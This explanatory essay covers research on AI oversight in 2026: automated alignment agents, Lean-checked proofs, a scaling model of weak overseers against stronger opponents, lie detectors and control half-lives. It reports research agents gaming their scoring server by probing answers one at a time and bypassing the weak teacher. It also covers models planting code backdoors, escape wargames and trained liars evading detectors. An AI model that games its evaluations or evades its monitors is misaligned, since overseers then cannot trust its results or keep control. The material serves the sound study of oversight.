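Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than the truth stands out to a model. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. They also tried training sets with hardly any wrong answers, and political statements that have no correct answer. None of the methods was reliable, including training on easy questions with known answers, and combining methods helped only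 partly. The models had 8 and 70 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better. But what people believe is likely to stand out to any model trained on their writing, so a model could learn to imitate people even without their labels.

### AI agents take on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given this research problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, and a server returned the PGR of each attempt.

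Two researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

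The comparison favours the agents. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test itself. Some went further and gamed the score:

- One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher.
- On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
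- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to discover the correct answers.
- They also tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that staff detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

Tests on other data better show what the agents achieved. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They tried only one method, and they suspect their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple.

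### Research with and without an automatic score

The experiment shows that AI can speed up oversight research as well as capabilities research, at least when a program can score the results. Anthropic chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". But computing PGR requires correct answers, and nobody will have those for the systems that motivate this research.

Later in the year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks could score (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026). The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They beat every idea from 28 experienced researchers, on average within about six hours, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cheated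 in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. The study also appeared under a narrower title that fits the evidence better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 supervised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, by creating training data for it. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced these scores. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so the test provides little evidence about wide capability gaps.

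Developers can usually measure progress in capability research well, because they can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research more often depends on judgements without clear criteria. For example, researchers must decide whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use, or whether ten reassuring experiments share the same flaw.

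That difference could make the capability gap compound. Suppose AI makes scorable research ten times as fast and other research 1.5 times as fast, and that 80% of capability work but only 30% of oversight work is scorable (all invented numbers). Capability research then becomes 4.7 times as fast and oversight research 2.0 times. If better AI makes scorable research a hundred times as fast while other research stays at 1.5 times, the figures become 7.1 and 2.1.

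Anthropic hopes a general weak-to-strong method would let developers train agents to assess work that no program can score, which would speed up the slower side. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could tell whether this had worked. If agents learn from human approval, the errors that remain will be mostly those that reviewers miss, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system.

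Even faults that a program can score may take longer to fix as AI systems improve. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training on one chip. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer to test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

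## Machine-checked proofs: verifying work that few people could produce

Mathematicians can use programs called proof assistants to check whether a proof is correct, even if none of the people overseeing the work could have produced it. Alignment researchers mostly lack a comparable tool. A proof assistant checks a proof step by step once someone has written it in a formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean.

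### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

A Lean proof consists of a statement, which specifies exactly what the theorem claims, and a proof term, a formal object that should establish that claim. A small program called the kernel checks the proof term against the statement and accepts or rejects the proof.

Take the claim that the square of every even number is even. A whole number *n* is even if some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k*. A proof of the claim is therefore a recipe that turns a suitable *k* for *n* into a suitable one for *n*². The recipe "use 2*k*²" works, because

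n² = (2k)² = 4k² = 2 × (2k²).

For *n* = 6, *k* is 3, the recipe gives 18, and 36 is twice 18. The kernel applies fixed rules of algebra that cover every *k* at once, rather than trying out numbers. If the proof had used *k*² instead, 4*k*² would have had to equal 2*k*² for every *k*, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The check is the same whether a student worked out 2*k*² or a program tried formulas at random until one passed. Long proofs contain millions of steps, but each is as mechanical as this one. An overseer can therefore accept a proof from an AI system far more capable than any mathematician, or even from one that is trying to cheat, as long as the kernel works and the statement is the right one.

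Kernels can have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false theorem through. An AI model rewarded for every accepted proof might find and exploit another. A second, independently written checker makes that harder because a false proof would have to get past both. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent checkers accepted the proof.

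### What AI systems proved in autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that shrinks as its speed grows without bound, although its energy stays finite.

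A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 years to get through it all. Nobody has to read any of it to know that the theorem is true. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

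Yang–Mills theory describes the forces between the particles inside atomic nuclei. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. This settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", concerns the mass of the theory's lightest particle.

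On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. This conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in 1979, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both combine one product for every way of picking a number from each row without using a column twice, but the determinant subtracts some of the products while the permanent adds them all. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant. The theorem shows that any method of computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes an amount of work that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

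Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle the more famous question of P and NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Ordinary computers can manipulate ones and zeros in other ways, which might allow other shortcuts.

AI systems have also written formal proofs of theorems that people had already proved. The table gives the length of several proofs and the time a person would need to read each, assuming 500 lines an hour.

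| Theorem | New in 2026? | Lines of Lean | Full-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof | Yes | 73,000 | 4 weeks |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI's proof | Yes | 440,000 | 5 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | No | 13 million | 13 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | about 17 million | 17 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | No | 43.1 million | 43 years |

The first two figures come from *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. The Riemann hypothesis figure comes from *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article by the Chinese popular-science publisher 果壳.

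Checking a proof takes no insight but can take a lot of hardware. When Buzzard tried to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Formal checking can also correct experts. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that their AI agents' work exposed a problem in one of the published arguments, which they had to work around.

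In October, OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that solving certain logic puzzles always takes exponentially growing amounts of work. Hundreds of papers had assumed it, 杨 reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), and two of the three experts OpenAI asked to lead the review had helped propose it. A judge who weighed plausibility, as people did in the debate experiments, would probably have sided with the hypothesis, but Lean accepted the disproof.

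### Proofs about software

Computer programs are mathematical objects too, so one can prove theorems about what they will do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because a property that doesn't hold can't be proved.

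By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof establishes more. It shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's theorem about one library, for a type of chip called RISC-V, states only that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

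A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use, and attackers often exploit such errors. The theorem rules them out for every input within the limit. Ordinary testing could not do this, because even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. But a longer input or several threads running at once might still crash the program. The library might also return wrong answers without causing a memory error. The theorem doesn't cover any library function that the test programs never call.

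Even so, proofs of this kind would help a team whose AI writes more code each year than people can read. Machines can recheck the proofs after every change, so reviewers could stop looking for memory errors in the code the theorem covers, however many changes the team makes. They would still have to look for every other kind of fault.

### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

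That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure to find a proof exposes the error. Making a statement too weak is worse, because the error passes unnoticed and makes the AI's task easier. For example, suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof of this would pass. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might even learn to choose weak statements, much as Anthropic's research agents learned to exploit their scoring server.

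OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had a weakness of this kind. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the review committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) writes that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

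Setting those tests took rare expertise. The committee's chair, David Gross, has a Nobel Prize in physics. Another member, Michael Douglas, had recently helped put a much simpler quantum theory, one whose particles don't interact, into Lean. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) describes that project as a proof of concept. The committee could judge a proof it had not produced only because its members already knew what a correct theorem should state.

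Other gaps between a paper and its Lean code are easier to find. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code that Buzzard counts as accompanying a theorem. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

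A correct statement can also be narrower than readers expect. The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved by proving a breakdown under a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's theorem resolves it, but the theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force.

Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard estimates that the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. That is one line for every 7,700 in the whole proof, and a person could read them in a day or two. Checking that they are right would take much longer, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who said they had done it carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the formal list had left out a real group by mistake, for example, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. The proof doesn't rule out mistakes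 that make the list too long.

### Understanding the proof and crediting its sources

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. As they read, they learned methods they could use elsewhere. A reader who relies on the kernel to check a proof learns only that the theorem is true.

People already rely on machine checking in this way. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games, and the stronger form remained open until AI proved it. Yuen had received the write-up but hadn't had time to read it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* nevertheless begins by presuming that the proof is correct, partly because someone had reportedly put it into Lean. Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP lists Claude as its only author, and according to Naru News, no mathematician had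 worked through it two days after its release.

This hardly matters for the truth of those theorems. It matters more for oversight, because people who don't understand a field's latest results will find it harder to decide which theorem to ask for next, or to notice that a statement is slightly wrong. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss this and related problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries that others can reuse. If experts check each definition once and many proofs reuse it, the work of reading statements grows more slowly than the number of theorems.

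A checker can't show who deserves credit either, since a copied proof is as valid as an original one. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the approach behind recent work on the breakdown of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took it up with the help of Anthropic's models, and in August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down under an outside force.

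OpenAI says it started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster alleged that the company took on the Navier–Stokes problem because it had learned of the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and recognises their priority on the Euler result, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI's proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

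### Physics, where people wrote the answer key

Theoretical physicists do calculations that have definite answers but usually no formal statement for a kernel to check. To test AI on such calculations, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and his colleagues asked physicists for unpublished results, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Their test, TheoPhysEval, has 50 problems, each of which would take a leading expert about a day.

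Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes how quickly AI improved on a set of problems. Around May, a leading model failed the first problem Raju tried. By September, the best models could solve about 60% of the problems available at the time. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the completed set.

The physicists showed Astra the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong on the rest. According to 果壳, its responses still described the human answers as wrong and identified subtle errors in several of them. After rechecking, the physicists credited Astra with 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. If the corrections account for the whole rise in Astra's score, roughly one human answer in ten had been wrong.

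An answer key like that hides progress. If 10% of its answers are wrong, a system that always gives the right answer scores only 90%. Every model beyond a certain ability would score about the same, and the gap between AI and people would appear to have stopped growing when in fact the test could no longer measure the growth. The physicists avoided this mistake because Astra showed them where to look, and because checking a disputed step in a calculation is much easier than doing the whole thing.

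Raju doesn't plan a second edition. The contributors have already given their hardest calculations, and anything harder would be an open research question with no known answer to check against. Some researchers say they have used Astra to work out a new approach to quantum gravity, a long-sought theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics. No experiment or proof checker can currently test their approach.

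When nobody can check work quickly, its volume also becomes a problem. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the site where researchers in physics, mathematics and related fields post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

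The limit only rations the moderators' time. It doesn't help anyone tell a good paper from a bad one, and total submissions can still rise if more people submit. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions rose to 42,152 in the first month.

### How much of oversight can rest on proofs

Until recently, formal proofs were so expensive that few projects besides seL4 could justify one. If AI can produce a proof in a few days of computing, it becomes practical to specify far more. Many of the limits overseers want to place on AI agents are limits on software, such as which files an agent can open or whether it can delete its own logs. A company might prove, for example, that its payment server never sends more than $1,000 a day without a manager's signature. The theorem would be about the server, so it would hold however capable the agent became. The specification might fit on a page,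 and the company could reuse it for the next agent.

Sceptics can reply that the agent might persuade the manager to sign, or exploit a fault in the hardware, which the proof assumes works correctly. More importantly, much of what overseers want to know has no formal statement. Nobody has a definition of deception that a kernel could apply to a research report, and no theorem can establish that an experiment supports its conclusion or that a treatment suits a patient. A formal substitute would be one more proxy of the kind Christiano warned about, and a capable system could satisfy it while still deceiving people.

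The optimists have the better case about limiting what AI systems can do, but the sceptics have the better case about judging the quality of their work outside mathematics and well-specified software. Proof checkers may also widen the difference between those two fields and other work, because a kernel's output, like other automatic scores, makes a good reward in training.

Specifications can also become too large or complex for people to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main mathematical library, whose contents human experts check carefully. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups come from a library that AI wrote. Overseers can demand proofs of further facts that any correct definition must satisfy, as the Yang–Mills committee did,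 as long as someone knows which facts to demand.

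## A scaling model of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Proof checkers help only with work that has a formal statement. For everything else, a weaker overseer has to judge whether a stronger system is doing something wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models how often such oversight succeeds. It treats oversight as a game between two AI models, an overseer called the Guard and a usually stronger opponent called Houdini, which wins by getting past the Guard. No people played, so the results apply to human overseers only by analogy.

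### From general ability to skill at oversight

The researchers had models play each game in both roles and recorded how often each overseer beat each opponent. They then gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, choosing the ratings that best reproduced the win rates. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Plotting a model's rating in a role against its Chatbot Arena rating shows how much general ability helps in that role.

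They expected each plot to have three parts. It starts flat, because a model that can't follow the rules still loses after a small improvement. It then rises in a roughly straight line, whose slope is the number of points gained in the game per point of general ability. It ends flat, because a model that already plays perfectly can't play any better.

To test this shape, researchers had models write programs for a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The results showed all three parts of the shape. Once the models were good enough to find the winning method, more ability changed nothing, and the first player kept its advantage.

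An oversight contest could stabilize in the same way, and the rules would then determine which side had the advantage. The Lean kernel from the previous section is already an example, with rules that favour the overseer.

### Four games with different slopes

| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers vote on which player is their hidden enemy | Positive, and the steeper of the two | Positive |
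| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Positive | About zero |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a planted fault | Nearly zero | Steep |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI system in a role-played escape | Positive | About zero |

In three of the games, general ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. The exception is Backdoor Code, which is the game closest to what AI companies need from their reviewers.

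The steep slope there is less alarming than it might seem, because it comes from stronger models planting faults that worked more often. A working fault from a stronger model was no more likely to get past a given reviewer than one from a weaker model. Most of the successful faults were also simple enough to be obvious to a human reader. Real software spreads over many files, which would give an opponent more places to hide a fault.

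The debate result is less encouraging than it looks. The opponent in that game is a pair of debaters, one of which argues for the truth, so a stronger debating model improves the honest case as well as the dishonest one. This may be why the opponent's line is flat. The slopes in the table come from questions about common misconceptions, and a more capable judge may be able to answer more of them without the debate. On BoolQ, another question set, the lines for both roles were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

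### When a constant gap gets harder to oversee

The slopes matter because they determine what happens to oversight as both sides improve. As in the first section, let *a* be the AI's general ability, *h* the overseer's, and *g* = *a* − *h* the gap. Call the overseer's slope *u* and the opponent's slope *v*. While both are on the rising parts of their lines, the overseer's disadvantage in the game is

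D = c + v·a − u·h,

where *c* depends on how much the rules favour the opponent. Since *a* = *h* + *g*, this equals

D = c + v·g + (v − u)·h.

If both sides gain one point of general ability, so that the gap *g* stays constant, the disadvantage changes by *v* − *u*. Oversight gets harder if the opponent's slope is steeper and easier if the overseer's is.

Suppose the contest starts even, the slopes are 0.8 for the opponent and 0.3 for the overseer (invented figures), and both sides gain 200 points. The overseer falls 100 points behind, and its success rate drops from 50% to 36%. If the slopes were swapped, its success rate would rise to 64%. In both cases, the gap between the two sides on a general index of AI progress would stay constant.

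The overseer may not even need to keep up. If it gains *s* points for each point the AI gains, the disadvantage changes by *v* − *s*·*u* per point, so oversight holds its level when

s = v / u.

In the first section's example, the AI gains 10 points a year and *s* is 0.6, so the general gap widens by 4 points a year. With slopes of 0.3 for the opponent and 0.8 for the overseer, the overseer's disadvantage in the game still shrinks by 1.8 points a year. With the slopes swapped, it grows by 6.2 points a year.

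In this model, the size of the disadvantage doesn't affect how fast it grows. If both sides improve at constant rates, the disadvantage grows or shrinks at a constant rate too. That rate makes a single, serious jump if the overseer reaches its ceiling while the opponent is still improving, because the overseer's further gains then no longer offset the opponent's. Compounding would require something the model leaves out, such as an *s* that falls as the gap grows.

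### Passing trust up a chain

A developer facing a wide gap could try to cross it in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues assume *n* equal steps, all of which must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

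p(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each *p* comes from the Elo formula, applied to the two models' ratings in the game. If both slopes are 1, every step has the same odds and the formula becomes

p(n) = [1 + 10^((c + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

Here *c* is the opponent's lead over an overseer of equal general ability, and *g*/*n* is the extra lead it gets from being one step above the overseer. Adding steps makes each step easier but creates more chances to fail.

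Suppose the target is 400 points more able in general than the first overseer, but the two are evenly matched in the game. The game must then favour overseers by 400 points, so *c* is −400. Oversight in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game and wins 76% of the time, so both win about 58% of the time (0.76²). With three steps, each overseer wins 82% of the time, but all three win only 56% of the time, so two steps are best.

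Now suppose the target is also 400 points ahead in the game, so that neither side has an advantage when the two are equally capable and *c* is 0. One step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, so both win only 6% of the time. Whenever the opponent is at least level with an equally capable overseer, each extra step lowers the overall chance of success.

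The same 400-point lead in the game can be much less of a problem when the general gap is wider. If the target were 1,200 points more able overall, the game would have to favour overseers by 800 points between equals. One step would still give 9%, but seven steps would give 83%. In games that favour overseers overwhelmingly, the best number of steps approaches

n = g × ln(10) / 400,

or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points that comes to nine.

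Steps of unequal size might do better, so these figures are lower bounds on what a chain could achieve under the model's assumptions. The pattern fits the earlier weak-label experiments, in which bootstrapping helped most where small gaps were easy to cross.

### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues also applied the formula to the slopes they had measured, using the best number of steps for each game. The version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* published at the NeurIPS conference gives these success rates at a general gap of 400 points:

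| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures, 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames. Debate has by far the highest rate of the four games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right in half of all debates. At this gap, the overseer in Debate does less than two percentage points better than guessing.

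Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the overseer. The slopes determine how the overseer's odds change as both sides improve, but its current odds also depend on where the two lines start, and in Wargames the opponent starts well ahead. An overseer's odds could improve every year while it still loses nine games out of ten. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts ahead and loses ground as models improve.

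Oversight succeeds less often as the gap widens. In their post on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers write that success quickly falls to almost zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. They conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer both starts ahead and gains more from general ability.

### The control half-life

A company would have to repeat all this for each new generation of models. Suppose that oversight fails with probability *p* in each round, and that a single failure means losing control permanently. The chance of still being in control after *t* rounds is (1 − *p*)^t. It reaches one half after

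ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

rounds, which Engels and colleagues call the control half-life once it is multiplied by the time between rounds. At a 10% failure rate it is about 6.6 rounds. With a new generation every six months, that would be a little over three years. At 1% it is 69 rounds, and at the failure rate for Debate in the table above it is barely one.

They call *p* the Compton constant. According to an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. If *p* were 3 in 100,000, the half-life would be about 23,000 rounds.

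The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, which is in dispute. Over many rounds, the trend in *p* matters more than its starting value. If *p* started at 1% and doubled every round because the overseer was falling behind, the chance of still being in control would drop below half in the sixth round instead of the sixty-ninth. If *p* started at 10% and halved every round, the company would have about an 81% chance of never losing control, so there would be no half-life.

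The games also assume that every strong model is trying to beat its overseer. If only one in ten were, Debate's failure rate of 48.3% would become 4.8% per round, and the half-life would be 14 rounds. Many real failures are reversible, so a missed fault in a program, for example, would rarely end human control. The half-life shows how quickly small risks add up, but the four success rates are not forecasts of losing control.

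### How far the numbers can be trusted

The chat ratings are a doubtful measure of general ability, because people vote for the answers they prefer. Engels and colleagues suspect this is why certain models played the counting game worse than expected from their ratings. Human reviewers have no rating on this scale, so nobody can say whether a programmer checking an AI agent's code is 100 points behind it or 1,000.

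A bigger problem is that the projections extend the fitted lines far beyond the data. The tested models had chat ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. The 10% success rate assumes that a steep line continues without ever flattening. But that line rose because stronger models produced more faults that worked, and they can't keep improving this way once nearly all their faults work. The projection for Backdoor Code is therefore probably too pessimistic, unless much stronger models also learn to hide faults better.

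Multiplying the chances at each step assumes that the steps are independent. For the chain of two steps with a 76% chance each, the product is 58%. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if the failures always happened together, because both overseers had the same blind spot, and 52% of the time if they never did. A more serious kind of dependence would arise if an overseer passed its own test while slightly compromised, then did a worse job on the next model. The games can't detect this because they test single steps.

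They also rely on models that deceived because they were told to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether such results carry over to models trained to lie. They tried four lie detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide some behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they knew what they were denying.

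The three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. This drop shows that an overseer's results against prompted deception can badly overstate its performance against trained deception. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. All 13 trained liars came from two base models of the same size, so the study doesn't show whether more capable ones would be easier or harder to catch.

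*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) casts doubt on whether a role has a stable slope. It examined how well a model's written reasoning lets an observer follow what the model is doing. As one small model got better at mathematics, its reasoning about mathematics became easier to monitor, but in other fields its reasoning often became harder to monitor as it improved. Another small model's reasoning became harder to monitor as it improved at mathematics and easier to monitor as it improved at programming. Engels and colleagues had found that slopes vary between games, and these results suggest that they also vary between models within one kind of task.

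An overseer with a flat slope may still be able to improve. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acting as safety monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best achievable score. More capable models did no better, as far as a sample of nine can show. A 20-line program could do the check perfectly, and the models scored at least 99.7% once their instructions specified what to compare. In the scaling model, the better instruction moves the overseer's whole line upwards, which a developer can do without waiting for a stronger overseer.

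An overseer also has to act on the problems it detects. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) simulated the sale of a used car between two AI models. The seller had information about a failing transmission and instructions to hide it. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often accepted an exploitative deal anyway or couldn't turn the warning into a fair counter-offer. In most of the games that Engels and colleagues used, an overseer wins by reaching the right verdict, whereas a buyer in this simulation could receive a correct warning and still get a bad deal.

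The scaling model also treats the overseer's ability as separate from the opponent's, which leaves out tools that developers build from the supervised model itself. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity and used it while preparing that model's training data. Answers that looked deceptive went to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the rest went to a cheap one that a plausible lie could fool. With the detector at its most sensitive setting, the share of deceptive answers that slipped through after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector worked better on larger models because they represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly.

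This kind of oversight could keep pace with a widening gap, but it depends on having the right training examples. Every lie in the experiment was detectable from the conversation alone, and a monitor that read the text would have done better than the detector. The detector also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. When set to catch 90% of lies from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, a detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest answers, while one trained on a different set of lies flagged at least 43%. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, the reliable reviewer would have to read about two honest answers for every lie caught with the first detector, and at least 47 with the second.

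## A model of whether monitoring keeps up with misbehaviour

The Elo-based model treats each round of oversight as a separate contest, but an AI system that gets past its overseers may go on to help build the next system and that system's monitors. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model of this feedback, written mainly by David Johnston. It tracks the AI labour used to build more AI, and projects how much of that labour will work against human oversight as people do a smaller share of the building.

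### Two kinds of AI labour

The model divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative shares task by task, so a system that misbehaves on one task in twenty adds 5% of its work to the uncooperative share and the rest to the cooperative share. A task counts as uncooperative if a later, better audit would flag what the AI did and the behaviour tends to carry over into successor systems. The model starts with five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Human labour then stays constant while AI labour grows, so the human share of total labour shrinks.

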